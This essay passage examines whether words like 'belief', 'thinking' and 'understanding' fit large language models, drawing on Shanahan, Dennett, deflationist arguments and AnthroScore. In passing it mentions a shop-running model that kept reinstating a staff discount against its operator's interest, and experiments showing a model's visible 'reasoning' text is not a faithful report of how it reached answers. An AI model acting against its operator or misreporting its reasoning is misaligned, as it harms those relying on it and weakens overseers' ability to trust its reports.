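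Some readers took Shanahan to mean that an LLM can't have beliefs because it only predicts the next word. He rejected that reading in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), where he argues that whether a word like "belief" is appropriate depends on the system. It fits a network on its own badly, because the network does nothing until software runs it. It fits a simple chatbot only loosely, because Shanahan applies "belief" first of all to creatures that can look at the world and change what they say in response, and the chatbot can't go and check whether a nearby pot is full. The word needs fewer caveats as developers give the system images, web searches, code and finally a robot's body.

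By that standard, the word applies better to the models of December 2026 than it did to BOT. When Claude submits a proof to Lean and gets an error message, its next attempt depends on Lean's result, which comes from outside Claude's own text and could have been different.

One of Shanahan's earlier arguments has also become weaker. In 2022 he wrote that a network's internal mechanisms can't in themselves be sensitive to whether a sentence is true. Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*, describe an experiment in which a simple classifier, given only the activity from one layer of a small Llama model, separated true statements from false ones with 94% accuracy, though all the statements were unambiguous. Shanahan could reply that the network's activity tracks truth only because people wrote mostly true things in its training text. But people also learn many facts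 from what others have written.

Others want stricter rules. Emily Bender, who helped write the octopus and parrot papers, and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in their 2025 book *The AI Con* that "AI" is largely a marketing term. They would rather we named the particular kind of automation. A 2023 editorial in *Nature Reviews Physics*, which Keller and Eisenmann mention, recommended editing anthropomorphic language out of publications. Such a rule is easy to apply, but it would remove words that pass McDermott's test along with those that fail it.

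Kambhampati and colleagues argue that calling intermediate tokens "thinking" has misled researchers. DeepSeek presented R1-Zero's increasingly long outputs as progress in reasoning, and other groups later shortened such outputs and presented that as progress too. Both could be progress, since students may also write more as they learn a method and less once they have mastered it. But Kambhampati's group attributes the growth to the way this kind of training spreads the final reward evenly over the tokens.

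The earlier example shows how this could favor length. Each wrong response had an advantage of −0.6, which is −0.006 per token over 100 tokens but only −0.0006 per token over 1,000. Training therefore penalizes each token of a long wrong answer less. For right answers the same division favors short ones, so the overall effect depends on the mix of right and wrong answers. A researcher who accepts "thinking time" as an explanation has little reason to do this arithmetic.

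The mental vocabulary has also led to useful research. People ran the hint experiments because they took seriously the idea that a model's text reports its thinking, and the experiments showed where that idea fails. "Derivational trace", the replacement that Kambhampati and colleagues propose, isn't entirely neutral either, because it suggests that the text derives the answer, which they doubt. "Intermediate tokens" passes McDermott's test more easily, because it only describes what the text is made of and where it appears.

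### The case for mental words

The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that we are justified in describing something in mental terms when such descriptions predict its behavior well. In what he called the intentional stance, we predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Someone playing against a chess program could in principle predict its next move from the circuits or the code, but nobody could do this during a game. It works much better to assume that the program wants to win and has seen the threat to its queen.

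This works surprisingly often for LLMs. If a user asks for a polite letter turning down a wedding invitation, we can predict the letter quite well by assuming the model understands that the user doesn't want to go, while a list of the network's parameters would be useless. But the stance also fails where it would work for a reasonable person. Someone who treated the model in Anthropic's shop as a rational shopkeeper would not have predicted that it would bring back its staff discount.

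A functional account is more specific, because it identifies a mental process by what the process does, whatever the system is made of. On one simple version, a system reasons if it reaches its conclusion through intermediate states that carry relevant information, and if changing one of those states changes the conclusion to match. Claude 3.5 Haiku met this standard in the Dallas experiment, where replacing its Texas features with California ones changed its answer accordingly. The visible text of the networks trained on search traces from the wrong mazes did not meet it. A functionalist can therefore say that a network reasons but deny that the reasoning happens in the text labelled "reasoning".

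Keller and Eisenmann think that many objections to such language rest on two misconceptions. One is that a simple training objective must produce simple processing. Evolution selects for little more than survival and reproduction, yet animals defend territories and form social bonds because these behaviors help with both. Next-token prediction could similarly favor complicated internal machinery. The comparison shows only that this is possible, so to show that it has happened, Keller and Eisenmann turn to studies of network internals, including the Dallas example.

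The other misconception is that a system either has a mental ability at the human level or lacks it altogether. Tests of theory of mind, the ability to keep track of what other people believe, illustrate the problem. In one test, a character finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside, so she should believe that it contains chocolate. GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, could answer this correctly. The psychologist Tomer Ullman then made the bag transparent, and in many such variations the model's answers did not change as they should. He concluded that it probably had no theory of mind. Later researchers told models explicitly what a person can see through a transparent bag, and many of the errors disappeared. The models may therefore have had more trouble working out what the person could see than what she would believe.

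A graded view fits these results better than a yes-or-no answer. But someone who speaks of degrees of understanding has to supply a scale. Without one, "some understanding" is compatible with any failure, and one could credit even ELIZA with a little.

It also matters what the scale would measure. Keller and Eisenmann describe a recent framework that separates accounts of understanding based on ability from those based on internal models of the world. On an ability-based account, a machine understands a subject if it performs well enough, while the other kind also requires it to represent the subject properly internally. Two people could therefore agree about everything a model does and everything in its network but still disagree about whether it "understands".

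### Arguments from failure and from origin

The deflationary view is that we can explain what LLMs do without crediting them with mental states. *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025) examines two common arguments for this view. Two of its four authors work at Google, which sells LLMs.

They argue that if we had exchanged letters with a pen-pal for a lifetime, we would be sure the pen-pal had a mind, even if we had never met. They think we should presume the same of a machine that writes as coherently, until somebody gives us a reason not to. Deflationists reply that we already have reasons, in the ways these systems fail and in the way developers make them.

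If a student did well on one tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's, we would suspect that the student had memorized the first tutor's questions. The argument from failure applies the same reasoning to LLMs. Grzankowski and colleagues accept it, but only if a missing ability explains the failure better than anything else does. For example, LLMs became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". The network may receive that word as the three tokens "str", "aw" and "berry", without the separate letters, so the mistake seems to come more from the form of the input than from poor reasoning.

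Habit can also produce failures. In an old riddle, a boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because he is the surgeon's son. The expected answer is that the surgeon is his mother. Models have still given this answer when the story is changed so that the mother died in the crash. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Many answer "two", even though Noah built the Ark.

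These comparisons show that a failure needn't mean that an ability is missing, but researchers can explain a particular failure only by ruling out the alternatives. They came fairly close with the three-pair River Crossing puzzle, because neither spelling nor occasional slips can explain why the models of early 2025 failed it. Even that result supports only the conclusion that those models couldn't apply unfamiliar rules reliably. A deflationist would need a further argument to conclude that the models had no beliefs.

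That argument depends on how we define "belief", which no experiment on an LLM can settle. People tend to feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts what they believe. If that discomfort is part of having a belief, then a system without feelings has no beliefs, but if making simple assertions is enough, then even a very crude chatbot has them.

The argument from origin is that an LLM only predicts the next token, or only multiplies matrices, so we don't need mental states to explain its output. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that this works only if the mechanical explanation competes with the mental one and is better. Often the two don't compete. A neuroscientist can explain why someone reached for a glass by describing nerve signals, and it can still be true that the person was thirsty. Similarly, a model that completes "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is" has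 predicted a token, but the prediction is also a simple logical inference.

The mechanical explanation isn't always better, either. "It predicts the next token" fits a model whether it passes or fails the test with the transparent bag, so we can't use it to predict the result. "It has a theory of mind" predicts success on new stories, so researchers can find out if it's wrong.

This reply defeats the slogan, but not every deflationary explanation. Someone who suspected that models had learned to use every number in a school math problem could have predicted that they would subtract the five small kiwis. That explanation is specific, mentions no mental states and could have been shown to be wrong. Deflationists do best with explanations like this, but there is no reason to expect a single one to cover everything a model does.

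Grzankowski and colleagues end by endorsing what they call modest inflationism. They think we can reasonably speak of an LLM's beliefs and desires in a thin sense, where a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the usual part in producing behavior. To answer the charge that this only redefines "belief", they propose calling the thin kind "F-belief", after the philosopher Jerry Fodor, and argue that it is a real mental state even if human belief involves more. They recommend much more caution about attributing consciousness to LLMs.

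They support their view partly by pointing out that many people already talk about LLMs in mental terms, which they take as evidence of what the terms mean. This seems to be the weakest part of their case. Users learned some of this vocabulary from products with "Thinking" in their names, so their usage partly reflects the companies' choice of words. Companies are also unlikely to use a term like "F-beliefs" in their advertising, so the thin sense would be hard to keep thin in practice.

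### Errors in both directions

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe "anthropocentric bias", an error opposite to anthropomorphism. In one form, as Grzankowski and colleagues quote them, people assume that if an LLM solves a problem differently from humans, its solution can't be general. Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 in a way that nobody learns at school, but that doesn't tell us how well the method works. To find out, researchers would test it on many sums, including much longer ones.

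Quattrociocchi and colleagues can still argue that different processes may produce the same answers on ordinary problems and different answers on unusual ones. The charge of bias applies only if they assume, before anyone tests it, that the model's process will be the one that goes wrong.

Lujain Ibrahim and Myra Cheng take a middle position in a 2025 paper. They accept that human terms are often useful to researchers, but argue that the assumptions behind those terms can narrow the search for better methods. One such assumption is that a model should do its working in ordinary language. Kambhampati and colleagues mention early evidence that networks can do better when they pass along lists of numbers that don't correspond to any word. Researchers who thought of the working as an inner monologue might never have tried this. However, people couldn't read such working to look for mistakes or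 bad behavior.

Lin treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs have no understanding at all" as two versions of one misconception. Both confuse competence at tasks with agency, by which Lin means having something like beliefs, goals or moral standing, so people either infer agency from competence or dismiss the competence because they doubt the agency. Lin finds the dismissive version in the policies of two academic publishers, SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science, which state that these systems are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". Lin would ask which creative or critical tasks they mean, and how reliably a particular system does them. Without an answer, we can't tell whether the experiment in which writers preferred a specially trained model's passages counts against that claim.

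Lin advises describing what a system does in functional terms, specifying the tools and settings it used, and not treating a fluent style as evidence of beliefs or desires. This is sensible, though Lin's own description of LLMs as "simulators" is not quite neutral. The word suggests that what they produce isn't the real thing, as with a simulated storm, but a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts is a real proof even if a simulator produced it.

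### Rewriting one sentence

Take the earlier problem about binary digits, where the model's first result was 20 and its final answer, after a conversion to decimal, was 19. A journalist might write, "The model thought about it, realized its mistake and corrected it." The three verbs need different amounts of evidence:

| Original words | Neutral words | Evidence needed to keep the original |
|---|---|---|
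| "thought about it" | produced more tokens before answering | an agreed account of thinking that the process satisfies |
| "realized its mistake" | produced a second result that conflicted with the first | a test showing that the conflict changed what followed |
| "corrected it" | replaced 20 with 19 | the right answer, which is 19 |

A neutral version of the sentence would be, "The model produced 20, then generated a second calculation that gave 19 and text explaining the difference, and answered 19." The word "corrected" could stay, since anyone can check whether the answer was corrected.

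The neutral version is longer and supports fewer predictions. If a person realizes they made a mistake, we expect them to be able to point to it, avoid it in the next similar problem and stick to the correction tomorrow. The neutral sentence describes a single run and gives no reason to expect any of this. If the model does these things, the journalist's version is more useful to readers.

But the neutral version avoids predictions that may be false, as the returning shop discount shows. It also leaves open what caused the change, since the output could look the same if researchers had inserted "Wait" themselves. A model can produce "Wait" after a correct result and end up with a wrong one.

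We can improve on both sentences by measuring what the model does. In an invented example, a model's first result is wrong on 100 problems and right on another 100. It starts again on 60 of the first group and gets 45 of them right. It also starts again on 20 of the second group and gets 5 of them wrong. So 75% of restarts follow a real mistake, and restarting raises the number of right answers from 100 to 140. We could then say, "The model corrects 45% of its wrong first results and spoils 5% of its right ones." This doesn't claim that the model realizes anything, and a user learns much more from it about what to expect. Once someone has measured this, "it often corrects itself" is a fair summary.

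### Function and experience

Words such as "realized" are also risky because they describe both a change in what a system does and what that change feels like. Freire and colleagues report that people tend to attribute minds along two dimensions: agency, which includes planning, self-control and communication, and experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. A system could rank high in agency without having any experience, so evidence that it plans isn't evidence that it feels anything.

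People readily attribute both. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers watched a film of moving triangles and a circle and described it as a story of pursuit and fear. Ordinary grammar may encourage this. As Freire and colleagues note, "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France" presents ChatGPT as an intentional speaker, while "ChatGPT's output names Paris" does not.

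The argument from origin is much stronger against claims that LLMs have experiences than against claims that they reason. LLMs are trained on many descriptions of joy, pain and confusion by people who felt them, so we would expect an LLM to produce "I feel sad" in suitable places whether or not it felt anything. Grzankowski and colleagues accept that in this case the training explains the output well enough to compete with the explanation that the LLM feels sad. Whether a proof works, by contrast, doesn't depend on what the training data contained.

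LLMs' reports of experiences are poor evidence that they have them, but LLMs could still have experiences even if their reports are unreliable. Researchers still disagree about whether consciousness requires a body, which LLMs don't have. None of the main definitions of AGI mentions experience, so someone can consistently believe that AGI has arrived and that it has no experiences.

### Measuring the words and their effects

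Myra Cheng and colleagues developed a measure called AnthroScore in 2024 to find out how often writers describe technology in human terms. Software removes the name of the system from a sentence and uses a language model to estimate which pronoun would fit the gap. The score is

$$A = \log \frac{P(\text{a human pronoun, such as "she"})}{P(\text{a non-human pronoun, such as "it"})}.$$

Cheng and colleagues measured how strongly a sentence presents its subject as human by replacing the subject with a gap and comparing the probabilities of human and non-human pronouns there. If the gap in "___ thinks the answer is 12" gets a probability of 60% for human pronouns and 15% for non-human ones, the sentence scores $\log 4 \approx 1.4$. A sentence that fits both equally well scores zero. Across 15 years of research papers, scores rose over time and were highest in papers about language models. News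 headlines scored higher than the research they reported. Lin also cites evidence that anthropomorphic language has become more common in computer science papers and that news coverage amplifies it.

AnthroScore measures how writers frame a system, not whether the framing is fair. A skeptic's paper could score as high as a company's advertisement, because even a denial such as "___ doesn't understand the question" would probably get a high score, since we normally write such sentences about people.

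It is harder to show that the words change what readers believe. In 2024, Nanna Inie, Bender and two colleagues gave 954 people descriptions of invented AI products, written in human terms for some participants and without them for others. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the products described in human terms. The kind of product seemed to matter more. Bender has argued against such language for years, so this may not be the result she hoped for. But one survey about invented products can't show how a "thinking" label affects people who use a chatbot every day.

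Other studies have changed more than the words. Lin cites research in which human-like features of an interface altered people's judgments of accuracy and risk. Kambhampati and colleagues cite an experiment by Palod and colleagues as evidence that users trust the models too much. That experiment varied whether people saw the intermediate tokens, but not what the tokens were called, so it can't show that the word "thinking" misled anyone. To test that, researchers could show two groups the same text, call it "thinking" for one and "intermediate tokens" for the other, and compare how often each group accepts wrong answers.

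### "Intelligence" is a human word too

A consistent ban on describing models in human terms would have to cover "artificial general intelligence" and much of what skeptics write. "LLMs don't understand" uses the banned word as much as "LLMs understand" does, and Marcus's "deeply flawed imitators" describes models as doing something people do. Kambhampati and colleagues want the field to stop using such language, but they write that R1 will "babble pages and pages of text".

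Denying that a machine thinks requires a standard for thinking, just as claiming that it does, even though the denial credits the machine with nothing. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought that "a machine thinks" seemed somehow nonsensical, like asking what color the number 3 is. If he was right, no experiment could support the claim or the denial, just as none could show that the number 3 is colorless. Skeptics who cite failed puzzles as evidence that models don't reason must therefore accept that success on suitable puzzles would have been evidence that they do.

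Usage may also change without any discovery about machines. In 1950 Turing predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to "speak of machines thinking without expecting to be contradicted". People now routinely speak this way, but others still contradict them. Rapaport points out that "computer" once referred only to people who did calculations. By 1950 the word covered machines too, since Turing was distinguishing human computers from digital ones. The meaning of "thinking" could widen in the same way, or people might stop caring whether the word is literally true, as they have with the "smart" in "smartphone".

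If that happens, "GPT-6 Astra thinks" may come to sound as ordinary as "the computer is calculating", and skeptics will have lost the argument about the word "thinks". They could still be right that Astra can't do eight of the ten tasks in Marcus's bet with Brundage, since hardly any of those tasks depend on whether we call what Astra does thinking.
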